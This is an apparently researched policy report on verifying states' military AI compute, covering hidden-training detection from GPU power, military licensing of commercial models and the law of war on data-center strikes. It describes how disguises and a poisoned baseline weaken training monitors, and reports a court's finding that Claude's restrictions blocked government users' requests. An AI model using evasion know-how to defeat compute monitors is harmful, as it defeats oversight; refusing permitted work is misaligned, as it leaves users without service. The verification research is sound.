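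Customer-held keys protect data less well during computation, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt data before it can work on them. Some newer chips encrypt a job's memory and prevent the provider's software from reading it. The same technology might one day let a customer prove a particular fact about a job without revealing anything else about it. Until then, according to the study, a provider cannot verify which model or data a job uses without looking at confidential material.

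Providers usually can't see what customers do on the customers' own machines. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software there. The same may be true of an air-gapped enclave, depending on who runs it. If the provider's security-cleared staff maintain the machines, they presumably know how many chips are busy, but secrecy laws would stop them from telling a foreign inspector. Records of who asked a model what normally belong to the customer.

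The company that made the model may know even less. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can't monitor its models or shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had an interest in showing that it couldn't interfere with military operations. The claim is still plausible, since a model on a closed network can't send reports to its maker.

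### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's work for Israel's Unit 8200 shows what a provider may know about a military customer. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, draws on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit wanted to keep recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, far more than military servers could hold. In late 2021 its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built a separate, customized area within Azure.

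The 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands is equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Microsoft's servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. Even with leaked documents, the reporters could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its Israeli contracts by interviewing dozens of employees, reading documents and hiring an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the defense ministry had broken its terms of service. After the August report, a spokesperson said the company had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls.

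An Israeli intelligence source thought Microsoft's local staff must have known what the unit was storing. The unit had told them that it was out of space and that the files were audio, the source said, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The leaked documents also describe daily contact between the two teams. The source's account and Microsoft's could both be partly right if engineers in Israel understood more than managers in the United States did. Billing records can't settle the disagreement because they don't show what people were told or guessed.

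In its second review, Microsoft again did not examine the customer's content. Smith told employees that investigators had used only the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These were enough to confirm that the ministry used Dutch storage and AI services. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Smith also thanked The Guardian, because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

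Smith publicly announced the cutoff on September 25, 2025. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner, says that Microsoft had told Israeli officials late the previous week that the unit had violated its terms. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported in October that the review was still going on.

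Microsoft could tell from its own records who the customer was, which services it used and in which country. It learned about the alleged purpose from a newspaper, nearly four years after the meeting with Nadella. A foreign government would be in an even weaker position because it would have neither the records nor the staff.

### Recognizing AI work from its power draw

Several recent experiments try to identify a job without looking at its code or data. They work because AI training repeats a cycle in which the chips process a batch of examples, work out how to improve the model, and update its weights. The update puts less load on the chips than the earlier steps, which causes a recognizable dip in the current they draw. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it skips the last two steps of the cycle.

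*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) takes its measurements from counters built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar values once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, so they didn't have to trust software under the operator's control. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to record both declared work and hidden training, but built the detector from the declared work alone, so it flags anything that differs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates metering the power supply of a whole facility.

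| Study | What it measured | What it told apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on nine types of GPU | Training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU, in five-second recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU, over 23.4 hours | Declared inference and idling from hidden training | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
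| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | Training from inference | At least 96% of undisguised runs, 1% false alarms |

Network traffic provides similar information. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that a large training run will show steady use of tens of thousands of accelerators, regular exchanges between them and little contact with the internet. Inference receives questions and sends back answers, so it should have more outside traffic. The paper also cites a classifier that used server-level data to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, but warns that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

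The results are impressive for such simple measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp still detected training at least 99 percent of the time under three of the four disguises they tried. The fourth reduced the detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

These methods would be harder to use across a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a precise rate, but if it were typical, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A checker could reduce the number by monitoring a sample of chips or combining the readings of chips that work together. The method also depends on an initial recording of normal work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm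 later.

A facility meter does not require a probe on every chip, but it is poorly suited to mixed sites. In the simulation, the training run accounted for 90 percent of the facility's peak AI power. An enclave with 2 percent of a site would produce a far weaker signal, and civilian training elsewhere in the building would produce the same kind of signal. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can set it off.

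None of the four studies tried to separate military from civilian work. Their methods could help enforce a rule such as "this enclave runs only inference", but they can't show whether the inference is for an army. A site where civilian companies train models would set off the training detector whether or not the armed forces also used it.

### The same arithmetic for either purpose

When someone sends a question to a language model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. The chip multiplies these numbers by the model's weights, layer after layer, to produce the next token of the answer, and then repeats the process. For a standard model with N parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), the work is roughly

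FLOP ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens need about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, whether the user asked which cargo ships will be late or which vehicles in a convoy to strike first. The numbers differ between the two questions, but the chip performs the same operations on them. A longer question takes more computation, but its length doesn't depend on whether the user is a shipping clerk or a targeting officer.

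To use chips efficiently, AI services process many users' requests together in one batch and add or remove requests at every step. On a service that soldiers and civilians share, the shipping question and the targeting question could be in the same batch on the same chip, where a meter would measure only their combined current.

Content is sometimes visible from outside. Some models send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts, so the pattern of computation depends partly on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from this pattern. But an inspector who could recover the text of military questions this way could presumably recover everyone else's too, and few providers or governments would agree to that.

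An inspector who read the full text of a request might still be unable to tell whether the job was military. "Count the trucks in this picture" could come from a parking company, a relief agency or an artillery unit. The inspector would also need to know who sent the request, where the picture came from and how the answer was used, and most of that information is outside the data center. A direct connection to a military network would be a strong clue that a job was military, as would a batch of drone images from a war zone, though aid organizations use those too.

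The customer's identity is the best available substitute for a job's purpose. Providers already record it, and using it doesn't require anyone to read private data. However, it misclassifies some jobs. A defense ministry's payroll would count as military, and weapons work that contractors run on commercial accounts would count as civilian.

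## Models trained on civilian machines and used by the military

One of the main ways armed forces now get AI is by licensing models that companies trained for the general public. A defense ministry can license such a model a year after it was trained and run it in a secure room in another state. A declaration of the training site would truthfully describe the work there as commercial, so sorting jobs by customer would not reveal the later military use.

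### Where the compute goes

American companies rarely publish enough to estimate the computing used in each step, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and about 2.8 million chip-hours. In the table, a hypothetical army uses the model about as much as Pentagon staff used their own AI service in its first five months.

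| Step | Where it happens | Chip-hours | Likely entry in a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 14.8 trillion tokens | The developer's cluster | 2,800,000 | Commercial |
| License and transfer of the weights | Offices, then a drive or a one-way link | Almost none | None |
| Adaptation on 10 billion tokens of military text | An approved data center, or the developer's cluster | 1,800 | Defense, or commercial |
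| 50 million questions and answers of 2,000 tokens each | A defense enclave or government cloud | 21,000 | Defense, or civilian government |
| 300,000 agents that process 10 million tokens each | The same | 620,000 | The same |

The adaptation figure is based on DeepSeek's own rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. The table's daily-use figures are based on 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, because inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training. An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps, which takes far more tokens than answering a question.

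Training accounts for about 99 percent of the chip-hours without the agents and about 81 percent with them. Answering the questions over five months would keep only six chips busy around the clock, though the army would need a few dozen to handle demand during office hours. The agents would add about 170 chips. All these chips would fit in a few racks. Today's leading models are much larger (Grok 4 took about 150 times as much training compute), but even if the questions took a hundred times as much compute, they would keep only about 600 chips busy.

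### Each step in practice

Training serves all of a developer's future customers at once, so no part of it belongs to the armed forces. A state could in principle assign them a share later, based on who used the model, but nobody knows that share during training. The armed forces can still influence training. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. Under these contracts, the Defense Department could give the companies test data for military uses and brief them on missions and threats, partly to inform how they developed their technology. If a company improved its next model with this in mind, the extra computation would still count as commercial.

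A trained model can be moved quickly from civilian to military machines. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second line in about 90 minutes. Staff can move a model across an air gap on an encrypted drive or through a device that lets data flow only one way.

Anthropic built a set of Claude Gov models for American national security agencies, based on their feedback. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that Anthropic also planned to fine-tune outputs on the Defense Department's data. Until recently, models in classified settings could process secret documents but were not trained on them.

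In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing a plan to train commercial models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. A copy of a commercial model would be trained in an accredited data center on material such as surveillance reports. The department would own the data, and company staff would rarely see it. Officials wanted to test this first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* quotes Aalok Mehta, a former AI policy official at Google and OpenAI, on the danger of using one such model across the department, where people have different clearances. The department might therefore need copies in several enclaves, but each would start from the same civilian training.

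Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase. A government lawyer had confirmed it as the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours. Making a model refuse less often can matter a great deal to users, but it usually takes little compute, and a list of chips would not reveal it.

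### The Pentagon's contracts and users

The department's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, dates from December 2022. It covers every classification level and extends from headquarters to equipment in the field. Military offices place separate orders under it, up to a total of $9 billion. An order normally buys a service rather than particular machines, so even someone with all the orders would have trouble working out how many chips the department uses at one site.

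In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use AI for everyday work. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for unclassified work up to Level 5. ChatGPT Mil, the department's version of ChatGPT, is meant for planning, logistics and administrative tasks such as travel forms. According to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), data that staff enter stays in a separate environment and is not used for training.

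The department's AI users grew from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million in June, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

These numbers are a poor measure of compute. Michael said the 1.5 million used AI every day, which is hard to reconcile with the official figures from a month earlier. In its May release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. If each user had sent one prompt a day, the total would have been nearly 200 million. Most had probably tried the service only a few times.

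The same release says users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint of not being able to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. The department may be counting simple saved assistants as agents, in which case 10 million tokens per agent is much too high.

The eight companies in the May agreements for classified networks are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreements cover Level 6 and "Impact Level 7", a label for more highly classified work that does not appear in DISA's guide. An agreement does not mean that a company has a model running on these networks. Reflection, for example, had not publicly released any model by July, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary.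 But Michael's remarks in September confirm that users of the Maven targeting software had worked with both ChatGPT and Grok.

Warren (2026) also complained that the department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts beyond their permission for "lawful operational use". If Congress, which funds the work, can't get the terms, other governments are unlikely to learn them from a declaration.

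### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic says its Claude was the first leading model on the classified networks. The Pentagon began using it in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Claude spread widely because Anthropic had integrated it with software from Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work.

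In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic was a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude.

The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California called the measures before that court "illegal and baseless". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic said it was considering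 further review.

By then the Pentagon had mostly stopped using Claude for classified work. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of it had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael was a party to the dispute and had reason to make the switch sound easy, but his general account is plausible. A declaration of the hardware could have stayed the same after the switch, as it could have when Venado received OpenAI's model.

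OpenAI reached its own agreement in late February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a more active role for the supplier. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates its own safety software, including programs that flag forbidden requests, and engineers with clearances help the users. OpenAI says this will let it check independently that nobody crosses its limits. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could see nothing after delivery. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a particular strike on Iran, he did not know.

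OpenAI's arrangement lets someone outside the armed forces see how the military uses the model, but that person could not share what they see with a foreign inspector.

### Chinese models and the People's Liberation Army

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), appears to get models in similar ways. There is less public evidence than for the United States, and it comes mostly from research papers, procurement notices and American officials.

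In the best-documented case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into a military assistant called ChatBIT. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized, but it had published the weights, so it had no practical way to stop anyone from downloading them.

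Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would train 13 billion parameters on 50 million tokens, which needs 6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that in about three hours. Meta's training of Llama would have counted as commercial computing in the United States, and no declaration would plausibly include the Chinese share of the computing.

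DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so the PLA can use its models without asking the company. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official added that the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defense industry. Reuters could not verify this, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. That October, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

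A tender is good evidence that a military unit wanted a model, but much weaker evidence that the developer helped, because the winning bidder could be a small software company that downloaded the weights. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many private suppliers alongside the state defense groups. A supplier that rents civilian machines to build a PLA product would probably appear in a cloud provider's records as an ordinary business.

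In November 2025, the Financial Times described a White House memo alleging that Alibaba itself had given the PLA customer data and technical support for operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba said the claims were false, and the newspaper could not verify them. Depending on whether the memo is right, some of Alibaba's data centers may be mixed sites or entirely civilian. Either way, a Chinese declaration that their users are "commercial" would probably not persuade anyone who already believed the memo.

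### Taking over civilian capacity

A state can also increase its military compute by taking machines from civilian users, most simply by paying for them. One contract can cover a whole site, as when Anthropic got the use of all the chips at SpaceXAI's older Memphis site.

If a company refuses, the American government can use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company that receives a priority order must normally accept it and fill it before its other orders. It has 10 or 15 working days to reply, depending on the priority. The government can also make a company reserve capacity for future orders. The act covers services as well as goods, so it could plausibly apply to cloud computing, though there seems to be no public case of the Pentagon using it to commandeer cloud capacity. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

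During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act to make the company drop its restrictions, but it excluded the company instead. That may have been easier because other suppliers were available, as they would be for compute in most circumstances short of a major war.

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation, after it has ordered a mobilization. Other states would therefore probably have some warning of a formal requisition. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work even without a mobilization order. The government also has a great deal of informal influence over Chinese companies and might not need its formal powers.

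### How long a takeover takes

Even with legal power, the armed forces need time to move a job from one machine to another. The delay depends mainly on whether they already have an approved service at the site.

| Change | Main causes of delay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| More machines for an approved unclassified service | Displacing other customers | Minutes to weeks |
| A new model on an unclassified service | Security testing | Almost seven months for ChatGPT |
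| A different model on classified networks | Integration and testing | About six months for 90 percent of the work |
| A new classified enclave in an existing building | Facility approval, isolation and cleared staff | Probably many months |
| A new Top Secret cloud | All of these, plus construction | About three years in Australia's plan |

A provider can switch some machines from civilian to military use very quickly because it sells some capacity at a discount on the condition that it can take it back. Amazon gives these customers two minutes' notice. Customers with guaranteed capacity are harder to displace, and the provider would have to wait, compensate them or cite a government order. Their complaints would also be one of the few ways an outsider might hear about a sudden switch to military use.

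Large collections of data take longer to move than models do. The 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data that Microsoft reportedly held in the Netherlands would take about 11 days to transfer over a 100-gigabit-per-second line running at full speed. An army that already keeps its data in the same cloud region as the model avoids most of this delay.

Unclassified work can be slow to start. In February, the War Department announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported a new date in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, which was also missed. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the launch at the end of August to "months of security testing". Once a service is approved, however, the provider may only need to change its settings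 to give the service ten times as many chips.

Classified work has no such shortcut, if only because a provider can't quickly hire staff with clearances. A provider can prepare by keeping an approved hall half empty, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary room for growth. In a crisis, officials might also waive some of the rules.

The speed of the first change would trouble a rival most. A declaration that puts defense use at 2 percent could be correct when made and badly out of date within days. Under American rules, only unclassified work could grow this fast, but unclassified work at Levels 4 and 5 can include mission planning and some command systems.

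### Models on bases and in the field

Some military AI never runs in a large data center. The defense cloud contract includes equipment for places with poor connections, and Amazon has sold the department a data center in a container since 2023. Google offers a portable, air-gapped server that weighs about 100 pounds. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

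Vehicles and drones carry even smaller computers. In February 2025, the Chinese state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle, the P60, that Reuters described as running on DeepSeek's technology. In August 2026, The New York Times reported on fully autonomous drones guided by software on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. An Nvidia robotics chip draws up to about 60 watts, so a thousand drones with one chip each would use up to about 60 kilowatts, less than a single standard AI rack. The drones' makers may have trained the software in a commercial cloud, but the computing that guides a weapon happens on the drone.

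A supplier can refuse this kind of use. OpenAI's agreement rules out running its models on such devices, partly because they could power autonomous weapons. The limit applies only to OpenAI's products, and a developer that publishes its weights is unlikely to be able to enforce a similar one.

Conversely, under the Army's leasing program, a commercial operator may run a large data center on a base for mostly civilian customers. A rival that counted every machine on the base as military would overestimate the armed forces' compute there, perhaps by a very large factor. It would still miss military computing in nearby containers, laptops and vehicles.

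### Would custom military models need large clusters?

Armed forces may not stay satisfied with lightly adapted commercial models. If they trained their own models on secret data, they would have to use closed networks with dedicated chips, and an honest declaration would list those chips as defense capacity. Amazon plans 1.3 gigawatts of government computing, and the Pentagon plans centers of 100 megawatts or more, which suggests that large dedicated sites are coming.

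Adaptation can also require far more than the 1,800 chip-hours in the example. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the scores. xAI described running this stage for Grok 4 at about the same scale as the initial training. An army that did this with classified war games could need a cluster as big as the original developer's.

The size needed depends on the model. Repeating all of DeepSeek-V3's training in 90 days would take about 1,300 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 2.6 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Repeating Grok 4's training would take 320 megawatts and about 160,000 chips with the rounded specifications used in the earlier enclave example. The objection therefore holds for a state that wants to build a leading model in secret, but not for one satisfied with a model a year or two old.

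A state can also get a model more cheaply by letting a company do most of the training on unclassified simulations in a civilian cluster, then finishing the training in an enclave. The Pentagon's plan for classified training follows this pattern, since it starts with a copy of a commercial model. Training from scratch would make more sense for a state whose companies refused to cooperate, or one that distrusted every model it could buy or download.

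Daily use may be more likely than training to create large military clusters. If each of GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users had agents that processed 10 million tokens a day with a model like DeepSeek-V3, they would keep about 170,000 chips busy and draw about 340 megawatts, on the assumptions used earlier. A dedicated site of that size would be hard to leave out of a declaration. But GenAI.mil is an unclassified service whose users have a lot of paperwork, so the site might mostly handle administrative tasks such as travel forms, while the targeting software ran on a few racks elsewhere.

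## What a declaration exposes: attack and the law of war

A declaration that helps a rival judge a state's military AI could also help an enemy decide which buildings to bomb. This risk was mostly theoretical for data centers until March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine have since attacked each other's data centers. Whether such an attack is lawful depends mainly on what the armed forces do in the building, which is also what rivals most want a declaration to include.

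### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published that March, reports that Shahed-136 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on March 1. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone struck nearby. It is unclear whether that drone missed the data center or was aimed at something else. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centers.

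Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, fires, and water damage from firefighting. Like other providers, it divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more buildings spaced far enough apart that one accident shouldn't disable every zone. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), the attack impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the usual backup arrangements failed because several zones went down together. Three large Emirati banks reported outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery platform. Some firms with hardly any business in the Middle East learned only then that their workloads ran through the region.

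A drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, according to a Financial Times report cited by Georgia Tech. A second zone failed that month, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

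Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. State media said the US military was using AI systems hosted on Amazon's cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That may be true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but it isn't evidence that the three buildings hosted this work.

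Just Security and UNIDIR both found no public information that any armed force was using those buildings. Sensitive American defense data could have been there only under an exception to the Pentagon's rules on where such data is kept. Just Security suggests that if armed forces did use the sites, they were more likely running AI there than storing data, because delays matter in fast operations. That inference is weak for language models, because their delays depend little on distance.

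### Attacks since March

On March 11, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle as "enemy technology infrastructure", according to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon. In April, the Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI. State media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

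In July, the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main facility in Bahrain. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Amazon's cloud region there was already offline, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Guards described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, a reason unrelated to what the data center was doing.

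Iran's own data centers also came under attack. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran in early March, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. SMEX notes that one reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. On March 11, an apparently American or Israeli missile hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah.

In September, Russia began striking data centers in Kyiv, several of them in ordinary office buildings. On September 25 it hit a building housing one of the telecoms company Datagroup's data centers. Russia's defense ministry said the center processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). The attack killed at least three people and injured seven. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites, but a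 strike the next day shut down another company's data center, Cosmonova's, and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment in a Datagroup center.

Ukraine attacked three of the internet company Yandex's six Russian data centers within a week in October. The first, at Sasovo, is inside a machine-tool plant. It reportedly houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The strikes disrupted payments, deliveries and cloud services across Russia, and RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reports that repairs will take months.

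### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives, and any object that isn't one is civilian. The standard definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law, which consists of practices that states accept as legally required. It has two parts, and an object must meet both:

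- Effective contribution: the object contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Definite advantage: destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what it does now, and "purpose", meaning what the armed forces intend to do with it later.

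A site that runs targeting software for an army at war easily meets the first part. It usually meets the second as well, because destroying the site would disrupt the army's operations. The second part is harder to judge if the army has copies of the software elsewhere. Just Security argues that hitting one of several sites still brings a smaller but definite advantage, and UNIDIR also thinks the assessment should ignore backups. But if the army can restart its software at another site within minutes, the attacker gains very little, and that gain may be too small to count as "definite".

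A building is a lawful target only if it serves the armed forces itself. Its owner's defense contracts elsewhere don't count, so Amazon's classified regions in the United States don't make its buildings in Bahrain lawful targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly concludes that American ownership or ties are not enough. Iran's lists of companies are therefore insufficient unless Iran also had evidence about each site. A contract can matter if it concerns the building itself. Moffet and Travers give the example of a facility contracted to host future military AI. Just Security would require near certainty about such future use.

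Lawyers also disagree about how closely a data center's work must be connected to the fighting for it to be a lawful target. Under the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, an indirect contribution is enough, but a study group of the International Law Association wanted a close link. Just Security gives the example of a data center that only stores personnel records of civilian staff such as park rangers, which would not be a lawful target on either reading. A declaration that attributes 4 percent of a site's chip-hours to defense could cover anything from targeting to travel forms, so it would not by itself establish that the building is a lawful target, though an enemy might still treat it as one.

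A site that trained a model before the war, and does nothing for the armed forces now, is also civilian, because past use doesn't count. The Intercept asked whether Amazon's Indiana campus, where about 500,000 chips helped to build Claude, could be a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar at Harvard, replied that the answer depends on the facts at the time of the attack. The campus could be a target if it is adapting a model at that time that the armed forces use in operations.

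This line is hard to apply because AI developers rarely stop training. When a war starts, a large site may be training a general model that the armed forces will probably license a year later. That probably doesn't meet the near-certainty standard, but training on battlefield data for a defense ministry probably would. The status of the Sasovo supercomputers may depend on the same distinction. But if the machine-tool plant makes weapons parts, it could be a lawful target however the computers are used. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications offered for the Russian and Ukrainian strikes.

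### The rule for cases of doubt

An attacker must decide whether a building is a military objective before striking it. Attacking "to identify" its role, as Iranian television put it, reverses that order. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. The Pentagon's manual directs commanders to presume that it is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise.

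The rule allows some doubt, and how much depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. An attack made with more doubt than that is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Just Security concluded that the strikes were unlawful if the Amazon sites had no military use and were not almost certain to gain one later, but that the public evidence could not settle whether they had one. Moffet and Travers consider the strikes likely war crimes. The lack of public evidence of military use supports their view, but only weakly, because armed forces would normally keep such use secret.

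*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) argues that cloud computing makes the rule hard to apply, because outsiders can't see what a building is running and attackers will be in doubt about nearly every commercial data center. Attackers would abandon the rule if they treated all of these centers as military, but treating them all as civilian ignores the military work that some of them do.

On paper, a state benefits under the rule from saying nothing, because doubt about a building's use protects it from attack. A declaration of military use removes some of that doubt but not all of it, because the test concerns the building's use at the time of the attack and the declaration describes an earlier period. A state could move its military work out on the first day of a war, and an attacker relying on the previous year's declaration would then hit a civilian site.

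### How to treat a building with two uses

A dual-use object is one that serves military and civilian purposes at the same time. If its military use meets the two-part test, most lawyers accept that the whole object becomes a military objective. They disagree about how much its civilian parts still count.

Two further rules apply to any attack on a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm, such as choosing a different weapon.

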